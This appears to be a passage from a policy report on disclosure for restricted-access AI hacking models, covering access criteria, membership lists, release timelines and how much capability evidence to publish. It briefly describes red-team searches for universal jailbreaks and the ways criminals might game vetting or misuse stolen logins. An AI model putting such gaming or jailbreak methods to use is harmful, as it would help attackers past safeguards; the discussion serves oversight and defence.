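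The two companies differ more in their criteria. OpenAI promised in April to use "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks. Its Daybreak page now lists identity and trust verification, risk considerations, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. A small hospital can't tell from that last factor whether it would qualify. The requirements for individuals are more concrete. They need a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, though meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI was more forthcoming about GPT-Rosalind. During the preview, it used its *Request access* form to ask for research with a clear public benefit, a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety.

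Criteria that exclude people are the hardest to find. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed five factors that might explain why an organisation lacked access. Anthropic considered the legal environment in which an applicant operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It was also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Critics of Glasswing had been asking how Anthropic would handle such cases, and the list gave them specific criteria to dispute, although it named no countries. The current version of the page omits the list.

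Geographic limits can also appear only in the detailed terms. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations anywhere, but its plan for academic labs covers only US universities. A university lab in Lahore would need its institution to have a business or enterprise agreement with OpenAI. This partly answers the Digital Rights Foundation's question about researchers outside Western institutions, though the foundation probably hoped for wider access.

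### What academic programmes tell researchers

In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined whether public information about academic access covers what a researcher needs. On 19 September 2026, Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 schemes that offer researchers AI models, credits or computing time. Ten met the conditions for inclusion: six from AI developers, one from a public agency, and three from universities or a consortium. Each of the ten was coded in two separate passes, both assisted by an AI model, on questions such as who may apply, how long access lasts and who is liable.

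Nine of the ten schemes stated at least one eligibility condition, and five accepted only certain types of institution. Anthropic, for example, offers its team plan for scientists only to principal investigators or their equivalents at academic or nonprofit institutions, who can add the researchers in their labs. They were much vaguer about what happens after admission. Six schemes didn't state how long access lasts, seven reported nothing about use or results, and five to seven, depending on the pass, didn't state who was liable.

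The eligibility result probably overstates how open developers are, because Lavinda left out any scheme that hid its terms behind a login, a confidentiality agreement or a call to the sales team. Counting criteria was also unreliable. Two passes through the same documents produced counts of 54 and 37 eligibility conditions, because a long application form can count as one requirement or several. Scoring developers on how many criteria they publish would have the same problem.

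Lavinda also followed a single award, a workspace with 25 seats at a US university, as its lead researcher. University policy required a review even of free AI tools. Lavinda requested one and got an automatic ticket, but had no substantive reply 18 days later. The provider could count the workspace as awarded although the university had not yet authorised the lab's work. This is one case, and the account is Lavinda's own, but it shows how a count of admitted users can overstate access. Lavinda suggests that schemes also report how many awards are put to use, how long that takes, and whether use continues.

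The same gap can occur in the security programmes. On most products, approval for the Cyber Verification Program takes effect only after an administrator assigns it to the right people. Customers who reach Mythos through an outside cloud provider wait about five more business days. The number approved is different from the number using the model, and a developer could easily publish both.

### Do names give attackers a target list?

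A criminal who wants Mythos but can't pass the vetting might steal the login of someone who passed, and a public list of names would show whom to target. The list would also reveal which hospitals and power companies don't have access.

How much a published list helps attackers depends on who is on it. OpenAI's 17 companies included JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Attackers already knew that a huge bank is worth attacking and that it buys good security tools. Few people would guess that a particular regional water company had the same model, so naming it would reveal more. Anthropic has made roughly this distinction, naming some of the large firms in Glasswing's first group but only the industries in the second.

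Security rules can also make a stolen login less valuable. Red Team Access requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and sign-in methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords). Defense Access keys, which connect software to the model, expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop allowing them from 15 December 2026. A thief could still do harm in a week, but much less than with a permanent login.

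If a developer withholds the names, the public can't compare the members with its investors and largest customers, which is the most direct test for favouritism. Counts by category can't replace this test. An auditor who saw the full list could make the comparison and publish only the totals, for example that 20 of 60 members were already major customers. That seems better for utilities and hospitals than publishing their names, though it depends on the auditor being independent.

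### Can applicants game exact criteria?

Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access are a good test case because they are exact. A security firm can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as a recent credit for reporting a catalogued flaw or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without one can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A patient criminal group could meet this second set of requirements with a shell company, a website, two qualified accomplices and a cooperative client.

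But knowing the rules doesn't make them much easier to meet. The group would still have to wait out the year, find the two testers, pass business verification and then work under Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic also warns that matching the list doesn't guarantee approval. It prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, which is also hard to make up.

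A developer can therefore safely publish requirements that are hard to fake. Publishing the signs that reviewers use to spot fraud is riskier, because applicants who knew them could often avoid them easily. For example, a reviewer might notice that three supposedly unrelated firms had applied from the same address. If the developer published that check, fraudulent applicants could use different addresses.

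Vague criteria are hard to game, but decisions based on them are also hard to challenge. For example, outsiders can't tell exactly what OpenAI's factor about strengthening the security ecosystem means, so a refused applicant would struggle to show that OpenAI had misapplied it.

### Recipients who would rather not say

Some recipients may prefer neither to confirm nor deny that they have access. A power company might not want to reveal its defences, and a bank might have promised its clients confidentiality. US intelligence agencies respond to records requests this way when admitting that a record exists would reveal sensitive information.

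Security vendors tend to publicize their access. In August 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported ArmorCode's acceptance into the Cyber Verification Program, and Cycode announced its own. These firms sell security, so being vetted by Anthropic is good advertising. If a developer named only the members who agreed to be named, the list would fill up with vendors and give a poor idea of who uses the model.

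Naming the members who consent also weakens protection for those who don't. Refusing to confirm or deny membership works only if members with nothing to hide refuse too. If a notice gives the number of banks as ten and names the nine that consent, people in the industry could probably guess the tenth. The developer could avoid this by naming no members in sensitive categories, even those that consent, while leaving them free to announce themselves. Some information would still leak through those announcements, but the developer would not be naming anyone in those categories.

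Public bodies have a weaker case than private firms for keeping their access secret, because citizens have an interest in knowing which tools their police or health service can use. That interest is less pressing for AISI and CAISI, which examine the models on the public's behalf. OpenAI named both without obvious harm.

### Reporting numbers in bands

Publishing a range is a compromise between giving an exact count and giving none. US companies already do this for national security letters, which are demands from federal agencies for customer records that usually come with a gag order. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, a company may report the number of letters it has received only as a range. If it reports the letters separately from other national security demands, the ranges are 1,000 or 500 wide. If it combines all such demands, it may use ranges of 250, or of 100 in an annual report.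 Companies can therefore give more detail about the type of demand or about the number, but not both.

A developer could make the same trade-off, with wide bands for narrow categories and narrow bands for broad ones. But its lowest band should start at one instead of zero, because an access notice is supposed to inform people. The government wanted the letter counts blurred, and a company that received no letters can publish the same range as one that received 249. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to be more exact, and an appeals court ruled against it in 2023.

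The width of a published range has to suit the size of the programme. A range of 0 to 249 would hide everything about the size of Glasswing's first group and most of what matters about the size of the second. OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds" are in effect ranges too, but they are wide, running from about two thousand to ten thousand and from about two hundred to a thousand. OpenAI gave these figures as targets for an expansion in April.

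Whether a notice counts organisations or users matters as much as the band it gives. One organisation with Red Team Access could have anywhere from one tester to 75. If each of Model H's 60 organisations had 75 users, 4,500 people would have access to the model, but under Anthropic's limit for Specialized Access the most would be 1,500. A notice that counts organisations should therefore also give the cap on users.

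Publishing a category risks identifying its members when few organisations could belong to it, regardless of how many do. Listing "one hospital" reveals little in a country with thousands of hospitals, but listing "one national rail operator" effectively identifies the company. A developer can merge such a category into a broader one, such as transport.

### The rule for unapproved drugs

US drug makers already have to publish a policy on access to products that the public can't yet buy. A patient with a serious illness and no good alternative can ask a company for a drug that is still in trials, which regulators call expanded access. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, section 360bbb-0 of title 21 of the US Code has required makers of such drugs for serious conditions to make their policy for handling these requests public. The policy must contain:

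1. contact details
2. the procedure for making a request
3. the general criteria the company will use to judge it
4. how long the company expects to take to acknowledge it
5. a link or reference to the trial record that covers expanded access to the drug

The law states that posting a policy doesn't guarantee any patient the drug, and it lets the company revise the policy at any time. One general policy can cover all of a company's experimental drugs. The company doesn't have to publish how many requests it has granted, or to whom.

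This is a useful precedent because the seller can still refuse applicants, but they learn how it decides. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would already meet most of the requirements of an equivalent rule, since it publishes a procedure, detailed criteria and target times. OpenAI's Daybreak page gives a procedure and general factors but no target time.

The drug rule would be too weak for AI if copied unchanged. "General criteria" could be as loose as a promise to consider each case on its merits. Drug regulation can tolerate this partly because the Food and Drug Administration also has to allow each use, but no comparable public body reviews most decisions about AI access. An experimental drug also mostly endangers the patient, while a hacking model endangers other people, so an AI developer has more reason to check who applicants are and a stronger duty to explain how it checks. An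 access rule for AI could keep the drug rule's list of required contents, including the time limit, but replace "general criteria" with the evidence that each category of applicant must provide.

### A category field for Model H

The developer of Model H could fill in the part of its access notice about users as follows.

*Sixty organisations use Model H through a programming interface. Each may approve up to 25 people. Nobody outside the company has the weights.*

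| Category | Organisations | Evidence required | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of widely used operating systems, browsers and network equipment | 25–49 | Proof that the applicant maintains the product | Find and fix flaws in its own products |
| Operators of hospitals, power, water, telecoms and payment systems | 10–24 | Operating licence and a named head of security | Test its own systems |
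| Security firms | 10–24 | Testing accreditation, or a year in business and two certified testers | Test clients' systems with written permission and deliver finished reports |
| Maintainers of open-source software | 1–9 | Public record of maintaining the project | Find and fix flaws in that project |
| Government testers, named on the company's website | 2 | Agreement with the government | Evaluate the model |

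*Individuals may not apply unless they maintain an eligible open-source project. Applicants pay the same price as for the public model, and open-source maintainers pay nothing. The company decides alone, and replies to applications within ten working days. It updates these figures every three months.*

The hospital can now see that hospitals are eligible, what to send, what it would pay and when to expect a reply. If the developer rejects its application, the hospital will still need an individual notice giving the reason. The line about who decides is included because the developer may not make the final decision, as with the White House's list of trusted partners.

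An attacker learns that at least ten infrastructure operators have the model but not which ones. Publishing the exact total reveals slightly more than the bands alone. The minimums of the bands add up to 48, leaving 12 organisations to place, so there can be at most 37 software makers and 22 infrastructure operators. That is harmless here, but with smaller categories the developer should put the total in a band as well.

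Updating the table only every three months also protects members. If the developer updated it after every admission, and the infrastructure band moved from 1–9 to 10–24 in the same week that a hospital group advertised for a Model H administrator, readers could work out that the hospital group was the tenth member. A quarterly update combines that admission with every other arrival and departure in the same three months.

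## Publishing when restricted models will be released

A hospital that the developer of Model H has refused access to needs to know roughly when it will be able to buy the model like anyone else, and when criminals will get something as good. The developer controls only the first date, but it can help the hospital estimate both.

### Four kinds of timeline

A release commitment is easiest to verify when it gives a fixed date. On 14 August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), selected security partners could use it in controlled environments in the meantime. Anyone could check on 28 August whether Z.ai had released the weights.

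But a release date can arrive before the danger has passed. Z.ai planned to spend the two weeks testing and strengthening its controls, but acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Outside events can also prevent a developer from keeping to a date. Anthropic had promised subscribers Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, but the US government's order ended everyone's access on 12 June.

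A release condition, such as "when safeguards are strong enough", is tied more closely to the model's danger than a release date is. Outsiders can check whether the condition has been met only if the developer states a test, a passing score and who will run the test. Without those, the developer can loosen or tighten the condition depending on whether it wants to release the model.

With an outside trigger, the developer ends the restriction once rival models can do the same thing. The reasoning is that withholding a model protects nobody from an ability that people can get elsewhere. Outsiders can check for themselves whether the trigger has been met if the rival models are public and the developer has published its own scores, but they may disagree about what counts as "the same". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8%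 at finding known flaws, but only 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% at exploiting them.

A trigger also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's decisions. In 2025 OpenAI added a related clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

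The last kind is an open-ended restriction with a review date. The developer promises to reconsider the restriction by a certain day and publish the result, without promising to release the model, much as officials review some classified documents on a schedule. Outsiders can check whether the decision appears on time and addresses the original reasons for the restriction. However, a developer can renew the restriction indefinitely with a paragraph of boilerplate. Still, this is the most honest option for a developer that doesn't know when a model will be safe to release.

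### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI set a date to review its restrictions on GPT-2, a model that could continue a one-line prompt into a plausible news article. In February 2019 it withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a much smaller version and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. Over the next nine months it released successively larger versions, and GPT-2 became the standard example of a staged release.

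| Date in 2019 | Version published (number of weights) | Evidence OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Samples of the full model's writing and a list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | A list of factors in its decisions, including how soon others might copy the model |
| 20 August | 774 million | A survey in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
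| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, and no strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI missed its six-month review date by less than a week. In August it also published a useful forecast, saying that it planned to release the full model in a few months but that a research partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. The full model came out 11 weeks later.

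It is harder to tell how the evidence affected OpenAI's decisions. The survey made GPT-2 look more dangerous, but OpenAI still released a larger version. The lack of observed misuse and the progress of other groups probably mattered more. Two days after the August release, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI had listed copying as a factor in May, so a careful reader could have seen that it would affect the decisions, but not how much.

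Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* says that many people at the time thought OpenAI was overcautious. They may have been right that OpenAI overestimated the harm. But OpenAI could not take back any weights it had published, and releasing the model in stages let it see how people used one version before it released the next.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make that model generally available. Its eventual goal was to offer models of the same class to all users once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but it gave no date. It planned to test new safeguards on a weaker model first, and the next week it released Claude Opus 4.7 with those safeguards.

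Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45, on 22 May. In it, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards yet, but that it looked forward to a general release "in the near future". Six days later, near the end of its Opus 4.8 launch announcement, Anthropic said it expected to bring Mythos-class models to all customers "in the coming weeks". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported the plan the same day.

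Anthropic changed its message again on 2 June, writing in its post about new Glasswing partners that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release. It also predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Fable 5 came out on 9 June.

In April, outsiders could have predicted that a public model of this strength would follow a test of safeguards on an Opus model, but not whether it would take weeks or years. From 28 May, anyone who read to the end of the Opus 4.8 announcement could have predicted the release to within a few weeks. But a security team that followed only the Glasswing posts would have read on 2 June that the safeguards didn't exist yet. If it had also taken the estimate about rivals as a hint about Anthropic's own plans, it would have expected nothing before December. The announcement and the 2 June post could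 both have been accurate if the last tests finished that week, but they left readers with opposite impressions.

At launch, Anthropic published evidence that it had met its condition. Outsiders it paid had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. Other outside testers found none on long tasks either, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. One partner tried harmful single requests, some disguised with 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none.

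This is much better evidence than OpenAI gave for GPT-2, but Anthropic had not said beforehand how much testing would be enough. A thousand hours may have been the target from the start, or it may have been what the testers had managed by launch day. Anthropic was considering a stock market listing at the time, so outsiders had some reason to wonder which it was.

A release condition tied to outside events, such as a rival catching up, would have been no clearer. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, both in April 2026. Anthropic could therefore have argued that a rival had caught up in the month the restriction began.

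Vague release dates have covered very different lengths of time. Fable 5, due "in the coming weeks", came out after 12 days. On 9 June, Anthropic said its wider trusted access programme would come "soon", and it came 17 weeks later. One of the company's executives told Axios at the time that there was no clear timeline.

### The adaptation buffer

Release dates matter to people who will never use the model, because they indicate how long defenders have to prepare. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this time the adaptation buffer, which runs from when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI until that ability is widely available.

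Toner points out that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but once a model has reached a given level of ability, matching it quickly gets cheaper. On this view, restrictions can only delay the spread of that ability. A government that wanted to keep it from criminals forever would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, so its controls would become more intrusive and less effective. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar case, adding that restrictions are never failsafe and that they block good uses along with bad ones.

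Toner suggests lengthening this buffer by delaying the spread of the ability or by forecasting it earlier so that defenders can start sooner. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) likewise counts the useful time from the day a laboratory tells governments about an ability. If the developer of Model H finished training in January and told nobody until March, everyone would lose two months of the buffer.

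Defenders can also waste the time that restricted access gives them. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. Many people died when the policy ended, because China's vaccines were weaker than the Western ones and few of the vulnerable elderly had taken them. Hospitals, utilities and ports often lack the staff to use a new security tool even if they get one. They need money and people as well as the tool, and with a published timeline they would know how soon they need them.

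### How long a restriction on Model H protects anyone

Suppose Model H is the first model of its kind. Let *L* be the number of months between the day its partners start using it and the day somebody releases an equally good downloadable model. Let *p* be the number of months between finding a flaw and installing the fix on most machines. If the partners use Model H to find a flaw after month *L* − *p*, attackers will have an equally good model before most users have the fix. The partners therefore have *L* − *p* months to find flaws early enough for most users to get the fix first.

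In June, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated the lag at about eight months. The newest estimate for hacking ability is still Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months. The low end of AISI's range was four months.

Anthropic reported in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. By convention, security researchers usually then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. This makes *p* about two months. If the software's maintainers take the full 90 days that the convention allows them, and users then need 45 days, *p* is about four and a half months.

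| Lag before an open equivalent | Months left to find flaws if *p* is 2 | Months left to find flaws if *p* is 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 | 3.5 |
| 6.5 months | 4.5 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | None |

In the worst case, even a flaw that Model H found on its first day would still be unpatched on many machines when attackers got an equally capable model.

The column for quick fixes is probably too optimistic, because an average patching time counts only bugs that have been fixed. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them, and Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. Even if all 75 fixes came in the 45 days after Glasswing began, fixing the remaining 1,282 bugs at that rate would take more than two years. The rate should rise, because most maintainers were still early in their 90 days, and it may already be higher, because Anthropic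 thinks it missed some fixes. But several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down.

The delay before users install a fix is also becoming more dangerous. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes, published as code but not yet shipped to users, into working exploits for about $1,000 each. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. An attacker with a good model can therefore learn about a flaw from its fix, and users are exposed until they update.

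On these figures, the restriction on Model H would stop protecting most people after four to eight months. This would happen gradually, because open models catch up on some skills sooner than others. In August, GLM-5.3 already matched Mythos 5 at finding known flaws. But in July, the US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3, another leading open model, on 41 exploit tasks, and it failed to run code of its choosing on any of them. The most capable closed models succeeded on an average of 20 with their safeguards off.

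Once a comparable model can be downloaded, the restriction mainly stops people who can't run that model themselves. A hospital without access still loses just as much from the restriction, so the developer needs a better reason to keep it than it did before.

### Arguments against publishing a timeline

Publishing a release date helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders need months to hire staff, test patches and arrange downtime. Attackers need less notice because they can start using a new model the day it appears. When a developer releases a model on its own servers with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, attackers also don't get the dangerous capabilities. Critics could object that a date tells attackers when to be ready, and this objection is stronger when the date reveals the exact day on which the developer will remove a particular safeguard. A developer can avoid this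 by giving a quarter instead of a day.

A date might also push a company to release a model before it is ready, because missing a public deadline is embarrassing. This is a good reason not to promise a date for releasing weights, but a weaker one for a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw. Companies also seem able to tolerate the embarrassment, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. A developer can reduce the pressure further by publishing the condition for release alongside an estimated date, and by saying in advance that the condition takes priority.

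Finally, a timeline gives rivals information that could lead them to launch earlier. Some disclosure to rivals is unavoidable, and companies accept it when it benefits them. For example, Anthropic announced its plans for Mythos-class models 12 days before the release, in the marketing material for another product. Rivals learn something from a precise date, little from a three-month window, and even less from a condition about safeguards.

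### Google's 90-day deadlines

Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, has already faced most of these objections. It gives the maker of the software 90 days to fix a flaw and publishes the details at the deadline if the flaw hasn't been fixed. If the maker fixes it in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing.

The rule has caused conflict. In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month Project Zero kept the deadline but added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that have already scheduled a fix. Companies can't use the grace period simply because they want more time.

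In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws before anyone has fixed them. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the company and product, the date of the report, and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. The aim is to warn companies that build the affected software into their own products, so they can prepare to pass on the fix.

A developer could announce a restriction in the same way, disclosing within a week that it has restricted a model, what kind of ability is involved and when it will next review the decision. This would help a hospital plan but give an attacker very little information.

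But Project Zero's deadlines work partly because it already has the details of the vulnerability and can publish them without the software maker's consent. No outsider can release Model H if its developer misses a date. An access notice can at most commit the developer to publishing an explanation on that date, so that people will notice if it doesn't.

A developer that considers its release test too sensitive to publish could still show later that it had not rewritten the test to fit the results. It could adapt the method Anthropic has used for unfixed flaws. In April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details of many flaws and promised to reveal the details after a fix. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it produces the same code. The developer could publish a hash of its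 test when the restriction begins and reveal the test at release.

A developer that publishes a hash of its test should take two precautions. It should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, because otherwise people could guess likely wordings and check them against the hash. It should also publish only one hash for each restriction, so that it can't prepare several tests and reveal whichever one the model passed. Outsiders still can't use the hash to judge the test until the restriction is over, so a developer that can safely publish the test itself should do that.

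### A timeline field for Model H

Suppose Model H's 60 partners got access on 1 January 2027. The developer could fill in the timing part of its access notice like this.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Restricted since | 1 January 2027 |
| Condition for general availability | Two outside teams, named on the company's website, have spent 1,000 hours trying to get round the safeguards of the public version and have found no universal jailbreak |
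| Estimated date | July to September 2027. The condition takes priority over this estimate |
| Outside trigger | If a downloadable model comes within five points of Model H on public tests of both finding and exploiting flaws, the company will review the restriction within 14 days |
| Regular review | 1 April 2027, then every three months. The company will publish its decision the same day, even if nothing has changed |
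| Advice to defenders | Expect downloadable models of similar strength from about the middle of July 2027 |
| Weights | The company has no plans to release them |
| Changes | Earlier versions of this table stay online |

The outside trigger leads to a review rather than a release, so a careless rival can't force a release on its own. The trigger covers both finding and exploiting flaws because open models may match Model H at one long before the other. The estimated release date also has to allow time for the US government, which can ask to examine a top model for up to 30 days before release.

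The number of hours is open to argument. A thousand hours by skilled testers could be worth more than ten thousand by amateurs, and Anthropic's use of that figure doesn't make it the right one. But outsiders could at least object before the release, while the developer still had time to raise it.

The advice to defenders is probably the most useful entry for a hospital without access. It is a forecast based on the lag of six to seven months, and the developer should revise it at each review. A hospital that usually takes 45 days to install updates can count back from mid-July and see that any fix it receives after the end of May may come too late. It then has five months to speed up its updates.

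## Publishing the reasons: how much detail is safe and how much is useful

The hospital can now plan around Model H, but it still has only the developer's word that the model is too dangerous to sell to it. The developer could explain why in two words or in enough detail to guide an attack. The table gives six levels of detail between those extremes, with an entry for Model H at each. All the figures are fictional.

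| Level | What the developer publishes about Model H | Could an informed outsider dispute it? | Would it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For safety" | "We have limited access for safety reasons." | No | No |
| Field of risk | "Criminals could use Model H for cyberattacks." | Hardly, since the same is true of many public models | No |
| Ability and threshold | "Model H can turn a software flaw into a working attack without human help, which our safety framework classes as severe." | Partly, by comparing the claim with the framework | Slightly, by showing that the ability exists |
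| Aggregate test results | "Given 200 recently fixed flaws, Model H built working attacks for 90. The best downloadable model built 8." | Yes, especially if they can run the test on other models | Slightly, by showing how large the gap is |
| Who can do something new | "Of 20 programmers with no security training, 14 built an attack in a day with Model H. With the best downloadable model, 2 of 20 did." | Yes, by questioning the volunteers, the time limit or the comparison | Somewhat, by telling amateurs that they no longer need an expert |
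| Task, method or target | A description of the product, the type of flaw and the instructions that led Model H to it | Yes, by repeating the work | Yes, directly |

Outsiders can dispute a developer's reason for restricting access much more easily once the developer gives numbers. The details help an attacker only a little until they include instructions for repeating the results on a real target, which help much more. In cybersecurity, at least, a developer can usually publish test results and trials with people, but should leave out those instructions.

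The hospital should care more about trials, which measure what people can do with the model that they couldn't do before, than about tests of what the model can do. A model can score well on a test and still be useless to an amateur who doesn't know how to set it up.

How much detail is safe also depends on the subject. If a developer reveals too much about a software flaw, the software's maker can fix it, perhaps within weeks, but nobody can protect people against a new virus that quickly. A developer restricting a biology model should therefore stop higher up the table, or illustrate the skill with a harmless example. Anthropic chose such an example when it justified its block on biology with a test on a virus used in gene therapies.

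### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

Several of the reasons developers gave in 2026 belong near the top of the table. OpenAI named a field of risk when it said it worried that GPT-6 Cyber could supercharge cyberattacks, and it added a threshold by rating the model "Critical". For GPT-5.6, it named only the government that had asked for the limit. In the summary of its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic attributed the manner of release to the model's "powerful capabilities", which is barely more specific than "for safety".

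Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview in April was much fuller. Its *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a footnote candidly states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. But the company gave no threshold for that skill. Outsiders could therefore dispute whether the model was as good at hacking as Anthropic claimed, but not whether it was good enough for the company's own rules to require a restriction.

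The test results Anthropic published for Mythos Preview do little to explain why it restricted access to the model. Anthropic ran the model on 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of puzzles taken from hacking contests. The model solved every puzzle on all ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the test was "no longer sufficiently informative". A perfect score shows that a model can solve the hardest puzzle, but not how far its ability extends beyond that. On CyberGym, where a model gets a rough description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. That is a clear improvement, but it hardly justifies restricting access on its own.

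*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. The system card describes what appears to be the same test and adds that the model had 250 attempts, that the browser's sandbox (which contains the damage if part of the browser fails) was missing, and that nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview stayed ahead when Anthropic removed those two flaws. Without these details, readers could mistake the 181 exploits for 181 different ways into a complete browser.

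The system card also reports what the model failed to do. Outside testers found that it could carry out an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it could not complete a similar attack on simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. Attackers might use results like these to avoid targets where the model failed. The results are more useful to a hospital, which can learn from them that installing updates promptly and configuring systems carefully still worked.

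Anthropic gave less evidence about what the model lets people without security training do. Some of its engineers with no such formal training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This shows that untrained people can get an exploit this way. To show how much difference the model makes, Anthropic would need to count the engineers who tried and failed, and give another group the older model.

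### Counting the flaws

The claim that drew the most attention in April was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. Outsiders couldn't check it at the time, because software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the rest. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. That figure doesn't measure how often the model raises false alarms, and a model that raises thousands of them still needs skilled people to sort through them. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" and called for a law requiring developers to publish aggregate performance figures.

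In May, Anthropic reported that of 1,752 apparently serious flaws that reviewers had checked, mostly at outside security firms, 90.6% were real and 62.4% were of high or critical severity. But Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidates. Anthropic had also been sending reviewers the most severe findings first, so these rates may not hold for the rest.

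Anthropic also began a public ledger of its findings in open-source software, which outsiders have since used to challenge the company. In November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public and only 217 had fixes. VulnCheck also doubted Anthropic's latest claim that 94.2% of the checked findings were real, since the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports. The withdrawals are a fair reason for doubt, but the duplicates are a weaker one, because they can be real flaws that somebody else found first.

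The maintainer of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, reviewed 34 reports and judged that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck links those reports to a new Anthropic scanning service that leaves the checking to maintainers, so this error rate of more than half is probably closer to that of the model's unfiltered output on a well-tested program.

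However, the ledger covers only part of Project Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. The 217 fixes are therefore a poor measure of the programme as a whole.

VulnCheck's other main finding is that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. It took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But if restricting access worked, the result would be the same, because defenders would find and fix the flaws before anyone used them.

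Counts of flaws show how useful the model is to defenders, so they were the wrong evidence for the restriction. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried that the model could turn flaws into complete attacks.

### Aisle's challenge

Within days of the April announcement, Stanislav Fort of the security firm Aisle tested whether Mythos Preview was needed to find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how Fort cut out the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them downloadable. All eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

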